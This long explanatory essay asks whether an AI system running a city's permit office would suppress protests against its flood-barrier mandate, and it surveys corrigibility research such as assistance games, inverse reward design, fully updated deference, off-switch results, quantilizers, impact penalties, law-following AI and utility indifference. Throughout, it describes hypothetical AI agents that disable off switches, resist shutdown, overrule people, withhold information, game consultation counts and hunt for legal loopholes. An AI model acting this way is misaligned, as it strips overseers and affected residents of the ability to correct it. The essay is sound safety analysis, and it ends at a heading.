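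Hussain's results concern models that answer requests. They don't show what a model would do if it ran a permit office for months and learned on its own that fewer marches led to more finished barriers.

### The AI administrators that exist

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister for public procurement. Diella had begun as a virtual assistant on the government's online services portal. Rama said it would gradually take over decisions on public tenders and make them free of corruption, but the decree creating the post made him responsible for the system. The following month, he announced plans for 83 AI assistants, one for each of his party's members of parliament. Somebody still has to interpret what "free of corruption" means, and the government announced no formula for scoring it.

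American officials have come closer to giving an AI system a numerical target. *AI in Government* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) describes an "AI Deregulation Decision Tool" from the Department of Government Efficiency, which the Trump administration set up to cut spending and regulation. The department intended to use the tool to eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules. Legislators and officials in Ohio, Virginia and Congress have proposed similar uses of AI. Schneier and Sanders argue that such a tool cannot be objective because it serves people with a partisan agenda.

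The target of one-half belonged to those people, and they could abandon it. If it became the tool's fixed objective, a worker who objected that a rule kept a factory safe would be offering information about which goals are worth pursuing, and every rule saved by such objections would count as a loss. Neither the American tool nor Diella is publicly known to have a fixed numerical mandate of this kind, or the power to refuse a permit or direct police.

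A city could still build a maximiser from parts that are not maximisers. A language model could list the lawful conditions for a march, a forecasting program could estimate how each would affect the barrier's completion date, and a few lines of code could choose the condition with the best forecast. The whole system would satisfy the first premise, even if the language model followed its written guidance perfectly. That guidance might tell it to refuse to suppress a protest, but it would only be asked to list lawful permit conditions.

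## Would uncertainty about the objective remove the incentive?

Suppressing protest can serve a fixed objective because the administrator has nothing to learn from people who object to its goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes a design in which it could learn from them. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) argues that AI research has always followed a "standard model", in which people supply a fixed objective and a machine pursues it. This works for a game like Go, where the rules define winning. Outside such artificial settings, Russell sees very little chance that anyone can state an objective completely and correctly.

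In Russell's alternative, the machine's only objective is to satisfy people's preferences. It starts out unsure what those preferences are and learns about them from what people do. An administrator built this way would treat both its mandate and a march against that mandate as evidence of what people want. The mandate might carry more weight because a legislature debated it, but the residents' objection could still change the administrator's estimate of their preferences. Information about ends would now be useful to the administrator, even from residents who knew nothing about local conditions.

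### Why a statute leaves things out

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that drafters can't get the mandate right just by working harder, because an AI system's objective is like a contract. A complete contract would settle what each side must do and receive in every possible state of the world, and real contracts almost never do. A promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or peas that arrive rotten. If drafters could get the mandate right, the administrator would have little need to be uncertain about its objective.

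Most of the reasons contracts have gaps also apply to statutes. Drafters can't foresee every circumstance, and they stop looking when further thought seems too much trouble. They leave out things that no court could verify, such as whether a neighbourhood still feels like home. They leave other gaps on purpose, because they expect to renegotiate when they know more or trust a judge to fill in the rest. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that errors in an AI system's objective are routine, predictable and largely unavoidable.

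Adding more measurable goals may not help. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, the teachers may spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. A fixed salary can therefore work better than a precise incentive. Similarly, if a legislature wanted to protect life by the river and awarded points for benches, the administrator might build a barrier and put many benches behind it without protecting that life.

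People cope with incomplete contracts by inferring terms that aren't written down. Suppose someone is paid by the box to carry boxes across a room, and a vase appears in the way. The worker will walk around it, although the contract doesn't mention vases, while a robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock it over. The worker knows that an employer, a court or other people would object to the breakage. The worker can also tell when breaking the vase would be acceptable, for example if the boxes contain medical equipment that injured people urgently need.

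Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems that can predict what a community would condemn and count it as a loss. They don't propose writing one community's values into the machine, which they consider as impossible as writing a complete contract. On this view, the administrator could learn from a protest about a term that the drafters had left implicit, such as "build the barrier, but don't cut people off from the river". Anyone designing such a system would still have to deal with staged protests and decide whose protests should count.

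### Inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, turned the idea of an objective as evidence into a procedure. They assume that designers write an objective that works well in the situations they have in mind. A machine can then reason backwards from the written objective to what the designers probably wanted:

1. The designer has a true objective that they can't write down exactly, and a set of situations in mind.
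2. The designer writes an approximate objective. They are more likely to choose one that would produce good behaviour in those situations, as judged by the true objective.
3. For each candidate true objective, the machine calculates how likely a designer who held it would have been to write this approximation.
4. It uses Bayes' rule to turn those figures into a probability for each candidate.
5. In a new situation, it chooses a plan that does well even under the worst of the plausible candidates.

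In step 2, the probability that the designer writes the objective *w̃*, given the true objective *w*\*, is proportional to exp(βV). V is the average true value of the behaviour that *w̃* would produce in the designer's situations, and a larger β means a more skilful designer. Step 3 is hard to calculate exactly because it requires comparing *w̃* with every other objective the designer could have written and working out what the machine would have done under each, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use approximations.

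Suppose the drafters of the flood-barrier mandate had three towns in mind, all with only warehouses along the river. The mandate would have led to the same barriers in those towns whether or not the drafters valued access to the water, so their silence about access is no evidence that they thought it worthless. If an administrator thought there was a 50% chance that access mattered before it read the mandate, it should still think so afterwards.

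The silence would be stronger evidence if one of the towns had a popular riverside path. Suppose drafters who valued access would have left it out only 10 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for drafters who didn't. The probability that access matters would fall from 50 to 10 per cent. To make this inference, the administrator would need to know which cases the drafters had considered, perhaps from the records of a legislative committee.

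Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in a simulated world called Lavaland, where a robot has to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. The designer's map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the designer forgot that lava might exist. The test maps were 5 per cent lava. A robot that took the written objective literally had no reason to go around the lava, but one using inverse reward design avoided it.

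In a harder version, the robot had no label for lava, only 50 raw measurements for each square. It still avoided the lava when the designer based the objective directly on those measurements. All the methods had much more trouble when a program first classified every square as dirt, grass or target, because the program could mistake lava for the target. A city might cause a similar problem by sorting objections into fixed categories before the administrator saw them, because it could file a complaint about losing the river under noise.

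Step 5 is necessary because averaging across the candidates would cancel the machine's doubt, as in the earlier case of the barrier worth 85 points on average. But planning for the worst case also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, so it would go around a giant pot of gold. An equally cautious administrator might refuse to build any new kind of barrier, which would be dangerous in a city that floods.

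Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the machine to do better if it asks the designer follow-up questions. Protesters can answer such a question before the administrator asks it.

Legislatures could also give the administrator more than one document to learn from. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) describes a method in which designers write a separate objective for each environment, and the machine treats these as evidence about one underlying goal. The method made the designers' work easier and improved the results. An administrator could read the flood mandate alongside the laws on parks and public assembly. The assembly law would be evidence that the legislature valued protest itself.

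### The flood barrier under uncertainty

Suppose the administrator assigns a probability of 0.7 that the barrier is worth 100 points, and 0.3 that it is worth −150 because it would ruin the neighbourhood. Cancelling it is worth 0.

| What the administrator does | Average score if the barrier is good | Average score if it is bad | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes ahead regardless | 100 | −150 | 25 |
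| Defers to protest that stops every bad scheme and no good ones | 100 | 0 | 70 |
| Defers to protest that stops 80% of bad schemes and 10% of good ones | 90 | −30 | 54 |

Even the imperfect protest in the last row raises the administrator's expected score by 29 points. If the administrator gave up 5 points to suppress the protest completely, its expected score would be 20, which is 34 points lower than if it allowed the protest. Under the fixed objective, suppression raised its score by 23 points.

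The protesters don't have to be especially wise. If they still stopped 80 per cent of bad schemes, deferring to them would be worthwhile unless they blocked more than about 51 per cent of good ones. This limit is high because a bad barrier would do so much harm. If it were worth −50 instead of −150, the limit would fall to about 17 per cent.

A real city would have far more than two candidate objectives. Researchers use the term "assistance game" for this kind of problem, in which a person knows the goal and a machine has to work it out while helping. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, note that computing the best strategy for such games is intractable in general. They identify a class of games in which the machine can learn the goal in a single step, and demonstrate their method with building blocks. The method uses actions that serve the task equally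 well but reveal different goals. Residents do something similar when they march along the riverside path they want to keep, though any street would hold the same crowd.

### Fully updated deference

The administrator would learn from surveys, letters and past protests, so its doubt would shrink. Suppose it becomes 99 per cent confident that the barrier is good. Going ahead now has an expected score of 97.5, compared with 88.8 for deferring to the same imperfect protest. Deferring scores lower because few schemes would be bad, while the protest would still block 10 per cent of the good ones. The administrator stops deferring at about 92 per cent confidence. Above about 96 per cent, it would suppress the protest even if suppression itself took 5 points off its score.

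Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and his colleagues call this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with an AI that is sure people want the universe filled with paperclips in their favourite colour, but doesn't know which colour that is. When people try to switch it off, it asks for their favourite colour, learns that it is red and carries on, making red paperclips. An administrator that was unsure only whether people wanted a brick or concrete barrier would have the same fault, because it would learn from protesters about building materials but not about the river.

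The objection applies even before the administrator has learned much, because it can foresee that it will learn more. In the example where it is 70 per cent confident, suppose it could discover the barrier's true worth by reading residents' private messages, at a loss of 2 points. It would then build only if the barrier was good. If it let the protest go ahead, it would still lose one good barrier in ten, for an expected score of 61. If it also suppressed the protest, it would score 63. Both are higher than the 54 it gets by leaving the decision to the protest. Clark points out more generally that an agent with another source of the same information may prefer to disable its off switch, learn, and only then decide.

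One participant in the LessWrong discussion *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* points out that an agent stays cautious because it expects to learn more about its goal, and that the amount it expects to learn can fall towards zero quite fast.

In an exchange that Astral Codex Ten published, Russell objected to Yudkowsky that the paperclip AI is completely certain of something false, which could happen only if its designers had given every other goal a probability of zero. An AI that considered a broader range of goals possible would keep acting cautiously, observing and asking permission while it had more to learn. Russell also thought that a small error would be tolerable. If the designers had ruled out people's true goal, but the AI pursued one that gave people 99.9 per cent of the value, people would probably still do far better than by their own efforts.

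Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops exploring when it no longer expects to find evidence worth gathering, which can happen well before it is certain. He also believes that any learning rule we can currently state would settle on a goal far from what people value. Nobody would need to correct a machine with a perfect rule, but if the designers had made a mistake in the rule, the machine still wouldn't let them fix it. A participant in the LessWrong discussion accepts that even a successful system might resist shutdown, and so be "aligned but not corrigible", but thinks this would be fine.

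Astral Codex Ten suggests that the disagreement is about whether the AI could form a wrong model of people's wishes that nobody could correct. In public administration, this seems a serious risk. Drafters who forgot the river when they wrote the mandate could easily forget it again when they listed the candidate objectives. Russell's 99.9 per cent is also less reassuring for a city than for one person, because the missing 0.1 per cent might be everything that the residents of one street care about.

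Residents' wishes keep changing, however, as people move in and children grow up. An administrator that recognised this would always have more to learn, so it might never become confident enough to stop deferring. Deference might also come from something other than doubt. Clark cites Paul Christiano's suggestion that training could make deference a stable trait by rewarding it and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown.

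### When the prior is wrong

A machine's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns before seeing any evidence. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how an error in the prior or in the machine's model of people's preferences can make the whole design fail. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.) In Carey's example, an AI system can take a safe action worth 1 point or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The risky action's value depends on a fact about the person's preferences that only the person knows.

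There is also a 10 per cent chance that the system's reward function contains a plus sign where there should be a minus. The faulty system scores the disaster at 54 points instead of −50, so it prefers the risky action whatever the person's preferences are. It therefore ignores the person's advice, and if the person orders it to shut down, it ignores that too. The disaster happens in 5 per cent of cases and takes 2.5 points off the expected result. The person can never gain more than 2 points, so no strategy gives them a positive expected result. (A hard-coded shutdown command restores one, provided the system can't get around it.)

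The theorems in favour of deference don't apply here, because they assume that the machine reasons from a correct model. Carey replies that a shutdown button is meant for cases where every other safeguard has failed. Similarly, a city needs protest most when the drafters have made a mistake that nobody in the government has noticed.

Designers could look for such mistakes before giving the administrator full control. Carey discusses a proposal by Milli and colleagues in which the machine does what people recommend for a set number of steps, then checks whether its model would have predicted their choices. A city, for example, could have its administrator carry out the council's decisions for a year. But if no riverside project came up that year, the check would not reveal that the model gave no value to the river. Carey also warns that a system protected against some kinds of error will still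 resist correction when it has others.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate between Milli et al. and Carey about whether it is "a feature" or "a bug" that such systems may overrule people. Overruling people can spare them from their own mistakes if the system's model is accurate, but a system with a faulty model would overrule them just as readily when they are right.

*Human Control* (2023) sets out conditions that guarantee that an assistance-game system will shut down when it should. The system must control its own shutdown, be able to infer people's values from what it observes, and know everything else that they know. People must never ask it to shut down when there is no need. The flood-barrier protesters fail this last condition, because they block one good scheme in ten. An administrator might still defer to them, but the paper's proof wouldn't guarantee it.

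### Listening without deferring

Even an administrator with a reasonable prior may stop deferring if people sometimes give misleading signals. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes Rob, an AI assistant considering whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40, while asking first has an expected value of 40.5 if Alice's answers always reflect her preferences. If her answers misrepresent them more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, Rob does better to book without asking.

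Alice's answer could mislead Rob if he mishears it, or if she is lying or has deceived herself. Protest is likely to be a much less reliable signal than her answer. People stay at home because of the rain, or join a march because their friends are going.

Rob would still lose nothing by hearing Alice's answer, provided Rob could ignore it. With a 2 per cent error rate, Rob would book the hotel whatever she said. Neth therefore distinguishes valuing information from deferring, because an agent that defers gives up the option of going ahead after hearing "no".

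The flood-barrier administrator can also listen to a protest without deferring to it. If it starts out 70 per cent confident that the barrier is good, a protest strong enough to stop the work lowers its confidence to about 23 per cent, and it would choose to cancel the barrier. If it starts at 99 per cent, the same protest lowers its confidence only to about 93 per cent, and it would still prefer to keep building. In that case it could hold a public hearing and record every objection accurately without changing its plan.

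Neth accepts that Rob is in a sense acting rationally, and that this looks acceptable from outside if Rob's prior is reasonable. But the design was supposed to spare us from specifying people's preferences correctly, and specifying a correct prior over those preferences is presumably just as hard. A mistake matters most when nobody can reverse the result. Neth takes up Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the plan seemed good enough to Rob, Rob would carry it out without asking anyone.

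Some agents may not want the information. The theorem that free information never makes an agent worse off in expectation assumes that the agent maximises expected score and is certain to revise its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Neth points out that exact revision is computationally intractable. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may also avoid evidence because it might be misleading. This is awkward for inverse reward design, which relies on cautious planning to keep the robot out of the lava. Caution might stop an administrator from destroying something whose value it didn't understand, but it might also give the administrator a reason not to ask about that value.

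### What the residents don't know

The administrator may know things that the residents don't, such as what its drills have found underground. In the file-deletion example, private information like this sometimes made it better for the assistant to act without asking. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?*, also prove that an assistant never needs to avoid shutdown if it knows nothing that the person doesn't. However, they show that an assistant can defer less to people who are better informed.

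An invented example shows how this can happen. The administrator has drilled along the route and found either clay or sand, with equal probability. The residents don't know which, and they can only say yes or no to the work. On clay, the work is worth 4 points if they would use a new path on top of the barrier and −3 if they wouldn't. On sand, it is worth 10 points if there are no old cellars underneath and −10 if there are. In both cases, the two possibilities are equally likely.

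At first, the residents know only whether they would use the path. On clay, asking them is worth 2 points on average, compared with 0.5 for building without asking. On sand, their answer neither helps nor hurts, so the administrator can ask every time.

Then the residents find an old map of the cellars. The cellars could matter much more than the path, so the residents' best policy is now to say yes only if there are no cellars. On clay, the administrator learns nothing useful from that answer. Asking there is worth only 0.25 points, so it builds without asking. The residents know more and the average result has improved from 1 point to 2.75, but the administrator consults them less often.

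The administrator could avoid this by publishing what it found. Garber and colleagues prove that if the AI can communicate everything it has observed, it can leave the decision to the person with no loss. But an AI that can communicate only some of what it has observed can defer less than if it could communicate nothing, so a short public summary of the drilling results would not necessarily help.

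Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that if the administrator expects people to rewrite its objective, it may withhold information instead of publishing it, to influence the new version. They also describe an economic model in which an agent has less incentive to gather information if its principal has both the right and the knowledge to overrule it, so the principal can sometimes get better work by staying uninformed. A council that stayed uninformed for this reason would keep its legal right to stop the barrier but might never learn when to use it.

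They suggest that an AI system's willingness to seek human input could reveal how far its goals match people's, because a system with different goals loses more when people overrule it. But the administrator could easily manipulate a count of consultations by asking residents every month about the colour of the railings and never about the route. An auditor would need to check whether it had consulted them on the decisions they were most likely to reject.

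## Which other features of the objective would weaken the incentive?

An administrator that starts out unsure of its goal can still become confident enough to suppress a protest. Designers might therefore want safeguards that work whatever the administrator believes about the barrier. Most candidates would make it tolerate protest, but very few would make it learn from protest and revise what it tries to achieve.

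In the barrier example, the expected score is 70 if the administrator leaves the residents alone and 93 if it suppresses them. A different route that keeps the neighbourhood's access to the river would end the protest and score 88. A safeguard can change these scores, change how the administrator chooses among the three plans, or remove one of them.

### A target instead of a maximum

A mandate could require an expected score of 60 and give no credit for anything above it. Leaving the residents alone scores 70, so the administrator can meet the target without suppressing anyone.

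Suppressing protest meets the target too, so the mandate also needs a rule for choosing among acceptable plans. Otherwise the administrator might choose whichever plan it considers first. A rule to prefer the plan that uses the fewest resources would protect the residents here, because leaving them alone uses none.

A required score of 90 has the opposite effect. Leaving the residents alone and choosing the new route, which scores 88, both fall short, so suppression is the only acceptable plan. Even the target of 60 protects only protests that will probably fail. If the residents had more than a 40 per cent chance of stopping the barrier, leaving them alone would no longer meet the target, so the most persuasive protests would lose protection first.

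The wording of the mandate also matters. If it tells the administrator to make sure that the final score is at least 60, the administrator will maximise the probability of reaching 60. Moving the route guarantees that score, so the administrator will do that if it can. If no other route is available, it will suppress the protest, because suppression raises the probability from 70 to 98 per cent.

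### Choosing the way officials usually choose

In 2016 the researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, a decision-maker that limits how hard it searches for the best action. It works in four steps:

1. Start with the actions that a typical official might take and how often the official would take each.
2. Rank the actions by expected score.
3. Keep the best-scoring fraction *q*, measured by how often the official would take them.
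4. Pick from that fraction at random, giving more weight to the actions the official takes more often.

Suppose that in 100 similar disputes, officials left the protesters alone 90 times, moved the route 8 times and suppressed the protest twice. A quantilizer that keeps the top tenth has an 80 per cent chance of moving the route and a 20 per cent chance of suppressing the protest. If it keeps the top half, the chance of suppression falls to 4 per cent, but the expected score also falls, from 89 to about 74. A quantilizer that keeps the top fraction *q* can make no action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was among the officials.

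The protection therefore depends on how often the officials suppressed protests. If they had suppressed 10 or more of the 100, as Chinese county leaders under a petition target might have, the quantilizer that keeps the top tenth would suppress every time. Even with a 4 per cent chance of suppressing each protest, an administrator that faced 50 protests would suppress two of them on average.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The pick is very likely safe, even though nobody has checked each apple. The paper also points out two weaknesses. First, designers can keep adjusting the fraction to get better performance, but each adjustment adds risk and the system might fail suddenly. Second, a quantilizer has no particular reason to make the systems it builds quantilizers too, so an administrator that wrote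 the software for a new permit office might write a maximiser. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) leaves open how a quantilizer could set its own threshold. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), which defines quantilization formally, argues that many decision-makers besides perfect maximisers also tend to seek power.

AI companies use a related method when they train language models with reinforcement learning, penalising the model for moving too far from a reference version of itself. According to *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), such a penalty limits how much the model's behaviour changes but not the direction of the change. That is weak protection for a march, since moving it from Thursday to Saturday is a very small departure from normal practice. According to *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), staying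 close to a base model can reduce the risk from an objective fixed in advance, but it also limits how much value the system can produce.

### Penalties for side effects

A drafter could subtract points for suppression. Any penalty above 5 points would make the administrator move the route instead of suppressing protest. If no other route were available, the penalty would have to exceed 23 points to protect the residents, and for a barrier worth 1,000 points it would have to exceed 275. A fixed penalty would therefore fail on the largest projects. The drafter would also have to define suppression well enough to cover a change of date with a good excuse.

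Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, tried to avoid the need for a definition. Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue a range of other goals. The agent's score for action *a* in situation *s* becomes

R(*s*, *a*) − λ × PENALTY(*s*, *a*) / SCALE(*s*).

R is the original score. The designer lists some auxiliary goals. For each one, the agent estimates the most it could achieve after taking the action and the most after doing nothing, and takes the absolute difference. The penalty is the sum of these differences. SCALE keeps the units comparable, and λ sets how much the penalty counts.

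The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble what people want. In small grid worlds, Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and five were enough to stop an agent from irreversibly pushing a crate into a corner. An ordinary agent went straight to its goal, pushing the crate into the corner in one world and bumping into a person in another.

In one test that resembles the problem of protest, the agent would be shut down after two steps unless it disabled an off switch. Avoiding shutdown lets an agent achieve far more of almost any goal, so disabling the switch greatly changes its abilities. The agent left the switch alone under the full method, which penalizes gains in ability as well as losses, but disabled it under a version that penalized only losses. By the same reasoning, the full method would heavily penalize an administrator for suppressing a protest that was about to end its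 mandate. If the protest would only lead the council to cancel one barrier and leave the administrator in place, suppressing it would hardly change the administrator's abilities, so the penalty would be small.

The barrier itself has side effects too. If a quiet permit condition registers no impact, the penalty can protect the march only by making the barrier less attractive. The administrator leaves the residents alone when the barrier is worth less than about 18 points, so the penalty would have to remove about 82 of its 100 points. A city that needs flood protection would probably lower λ long before that.

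The choice of comparison can also create new problems. If the agent compares the world with how it was at the start, it has a reason to stop changes that were already under way. Such an administrator might treat a growing protest movement as one of these changes. If the agent compares the world with one in which it had never acted, it may undo its own good work. In the experiments, such an agent rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. The equivalent in a city would be an administrator that finished the barrier and then left the gates open in a storm.

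Turner and colleagues avoided both faults by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. They also had the agent look several steps ahead, because a version that looked only one step ahead disabled the off switch. An administrator would need to look much further ahead, since a refused permit might not affect the council's vote for months.

Later work gives reasons to doubt that the method will transfer to a city. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that such measures apply mainly to simple environments like grid worlds, because they require the agent to observe the state of its surroundings. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, add that the original method offers no principled way to choose λ for a given level of safety. They use a similar penalty but raise λ after each violation and lower it after good behaviour. In a text-based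 adventure game, this cut a language model's ethical violations from 21.5 to 12.7 per cent of steps at about the same reward. A stricter setting cut them to 6.2 per cent but also reduced the reward by about a quarter. The adjustment works only if somebody notices each violation, and a city might never notice that the administrator had quietly prevented a march.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested a more direct penalty on language-model agents that did favours for one another. Some of the favours were traps that could harm an absent team. Penalising the harm reduced it from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent of the trap favours, but the agents also granted fewer favours, 70.5 per cent instead of 77.5. Feedback that traced the damage to particular lines of code seemed to help them find safer ways to grant favours. An administrator scored only on barriers could instead use similar feedback to learn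 which permit conditions reduce turnout most.

### Laws the administrator must obey

An administrator that is only penalized for suppressing protest may still do it when the gain outweighs the penalty, so a hard constraint would instead remove suppression from its permitted actions. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) proposes such constraints for AI agents, starting with those that governments use. The agents would refuse to break a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law, even if their superiors told them to.

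O'Keefe and colleagues contrast a law-following agent with American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", who cares about the law only because of what happens to people who break it. Suppose illegally obstructing the residents' march carries a penalty of 100 points, but the authorities detect it only 10 per cent of the time. The expected penalty of 10 points lowers the expected score for suppression to 83. If no other route is available, an administrator that reasons like the bad man still suppresses the march, because leaving it alone scores only 70, whereas a law-following administrator doesn't consider obstructing it.

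The case for the constraint is strongest in government because other legal remedies are weak there. In the United States, people can sue a state official who violates their constitutional rights, but an AI system is not a "person" under the relevant statute. If the state is also immune, somebody harmed by an AI official may have no one to sue. The threat of prison would not deter an AI official either. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that scholars at the workshop disagreed about how well liability would control private companies' AI agents, but few disputed that it would be weak against governments' agents.

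The larger difficulty is that suppression can be lawful. Suppose the courts ruled out the insurance demand and the late approval in the earlier permit example. The administrator could still send the march through an industrial estate on Saturday, which would cut the chance of losing the barrier to 9 per cent. Even with the full 5 points deducted, this would score 86, slightly less than the 88 for moving the barrier's route but far more than the 70 for leaving the residents alone. An administrator with no other route for the barrier would therefore still divert the march.

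Trained language models can find gaps of this kind. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, rebuilt 32 real sets of rules as they stood before lawmakers closed known loopholes. They gave a model the rules and a scoring scheme, without asking it to look for loopholes, and rewarded plans that scored well in a simulation. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, they added a rule against it and continued the training. The model found 61 per cent of the historical loopholes. A copy without this training found 54 per cent when it produced the same number of plans, so the training improved an ability the model already had.

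The new rules often closed a shallow version of a loophole but left the underlying weakness, so the model moved on to subtler versions. Refusals rarely helped, because the request looked like an ordinary task of getting a high score. The experiment used another language model to simulate a society much simpler than a real city. Liu and colleagues note that the same search could help reveal weaknesses in rules. A legislature could run it against a draft assembly law to see which permit conditions came up.

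Scale can also make a lawful act harmful. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that laws written for people may not cover acts that do little harm unless a system performs them at superhuman speed or in very large numbers. A clerk who asks for a missing stewarding plan inconveniences one group, but a system could find a missing detail in every application for a protest that threatened a project.

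Designers might tell the administrator to follow the purpose of the law as well as its wording. An assembly law exists partly so that people can put their case to those in power, and postponing the march until after the vote defeats that purpose. But *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) argues that working out a law's purpose requires moral and social judgement, which brings back the problem of giving an AI system the right values. Hernandez Delgado also warns of "performative compliance", in which a system obeys the law during tests and breaks it when supervision weakens.

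Very strict obedience could itself harm protesters. If a permit office is required to reject late forms, a human clerk might still accept one that arrives ten minutes late, while a strict program would reject it. The workshop report raises the same concern about automated compliance, which can enforce laws more aggressively than legislators expected. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that an AI agent should probably not treat every law as absolute, and that legal systems need some disobedience to develop.

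### Giving no credit for a smaller protest

A different approach lets the administrator affect the protest but gives it no credit for doing so. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) divides the world into ordinary parts and "delicate" ones. A part is delicate if it is hard to write a good score for and if deliberately manipulating it can easily do harm. The agent scores each action as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under some default behaviour, so it counts only the effects that reach its goal by other paths.

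Protest seems to fit the definition. Nobody can easily write down the right amount of it, and an official can do a lot of damage by trying to control it. If the designers treat the protest as delicate, the administrator scores every plan as if the residents still had a 30 per cent chance of stopping the barrier:

- leave the protest alone: 0.70 × 100 = 70
- suppress it: 0.70 × 100 − 5 = 65

Suppression now only uses up resources. It scores 5 points lower than not suppressing, whatever the natural chance is, so the result doesn't depend on estimating the 30 per cent correctly.

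Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1. A short path gives 10, but a person is standing on it beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The path-specific agent scores its plans as if the person will stay on the path, so it goes the long way. But if the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path. Similarly, an administrator of this type would go on building if another agency banned the march, and would have no reason to object to the ban.

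Removing the incentive is enough only if the protest is "stable", meaning that actions taken for other reasons are unlikely to damage it. An organiser with little time and money may give up because building work has closed the square, even if nobody closed it to stop the protest. In a simulated recommender system, the method slowed the drift in users' tastes with little loss of accuracy. It didn't stop the drift, because users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

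The designers also have to estimate what would have happened under the default behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues show that, beyond a single step, experiments generally can't identify this without further assumptions. In practice, the designers would need to simulate how the protest would have gone, which is hard to do for a city.

The method can also remove the administrator's reason to compromise. Suppose the new route earned 95 points instead of 88. An ordinary maximiser would build it, since suppression scores only 93. But if the administrator gets no credit for reducing the protest in any way, the new route scores 0.70 × 95, or 66.5, and the administrator keeps the old route.

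Designers could avoid this by withholding credit only for influence through permits, police and publicity, while still counting the effect of the route itself. Even the 88-point route would then beat both alternatives. But the designers would have to decide in advance which ways of shrinking a protest count as answering it, and an administrator that could gain credit for a smaller protest would have a reason to look for a channel they had missed.

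### Not minding whether the residents win

Designers could make the administrator indifferent to the protest's success instead of controlling how it scores its influence on the protest. Stuart Armstrong suggested compensating an agent for being stopped, and Nate Soares and colleagues examined the idea in a 2015 paper on corrigibility, an agent's willingness to accept correction. If the residents stop the barrier, the administrator receives the score it would otherwise have expected. Leaving them alone is then worth 100 whether they win or lose, while suppression is worth 95.

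The compensation has to be exact. If it were 110 points, the administrator would gain by being stopped and might provoke a protest. If it stayed at 100 after the builders hit soft ground and the barrier's expected value fell to 60, the administrator would again prefer to be stopped. Turner and colleagues describe the aim as an agent that has a reason to accept shutdown but no reason to shut itself down.

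A worse side effect of exact compensation is that the administrator plans as if nobody will stop it. Suppose it can finish the new barrier a month sooner by demolishing the old dyke before the council votes. If the council then cancels the project, the city has no protection at all, but the administrator has lost nothing. It also has no reason to move the route, warn the council about a problem or repair the system residents use to lodge objections. Its indifference removes its motive to suppress the protest, but also any motive to listen to the residents' case for the river.

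The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes a variation that uses incomplete preferences. An agent's preferences are incomplete if it neither prefers one of two outcomes nor regards them as equally good. For example, someone might have no preference between a career in law and one in music, and still have none after the law firm offers another 10 pounds a year. If they regarded the two careers as equally good, the extra 10 pounds would make them prefer law. In the same way, Thornley's agent has no preference between being shut down sooner and later, but it has ordinary preferences among outcomes with the same shutdown time.

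An administrator could have the same kind of gap between a finished barrier and a cancelled one. It would then compare plans separately for the two cases:

| Plan | Score if the barrier is finished | Score if the residents stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the protest alone | 100 | 0 |
| Suppress it | 95 | −5 |

Suppression loses 5 points in both cases. Its only advantage was to make the first case more likely, and the administrator no longer has any preference about that. Designers also avoid the risk of miscalculating compensation, since none is needed. It is less certain whether they could train such a gap into a capable system, or whether the gap would survive a long series of decisions in which the system could get a higher score by closing it.

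Compensation, incomplete preferences and path-specific scoring all rely on suppression losing the administrator some points. Suppose that closing the square also let lorries reach the site faster, which was worth 6 points. Suppression would then gain the administrator 1 point overall, even without counting any effect on the protest. An administrator with any of these designs would close the square, so a law would still be needed to keep it open.

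### Mandates that expire or change

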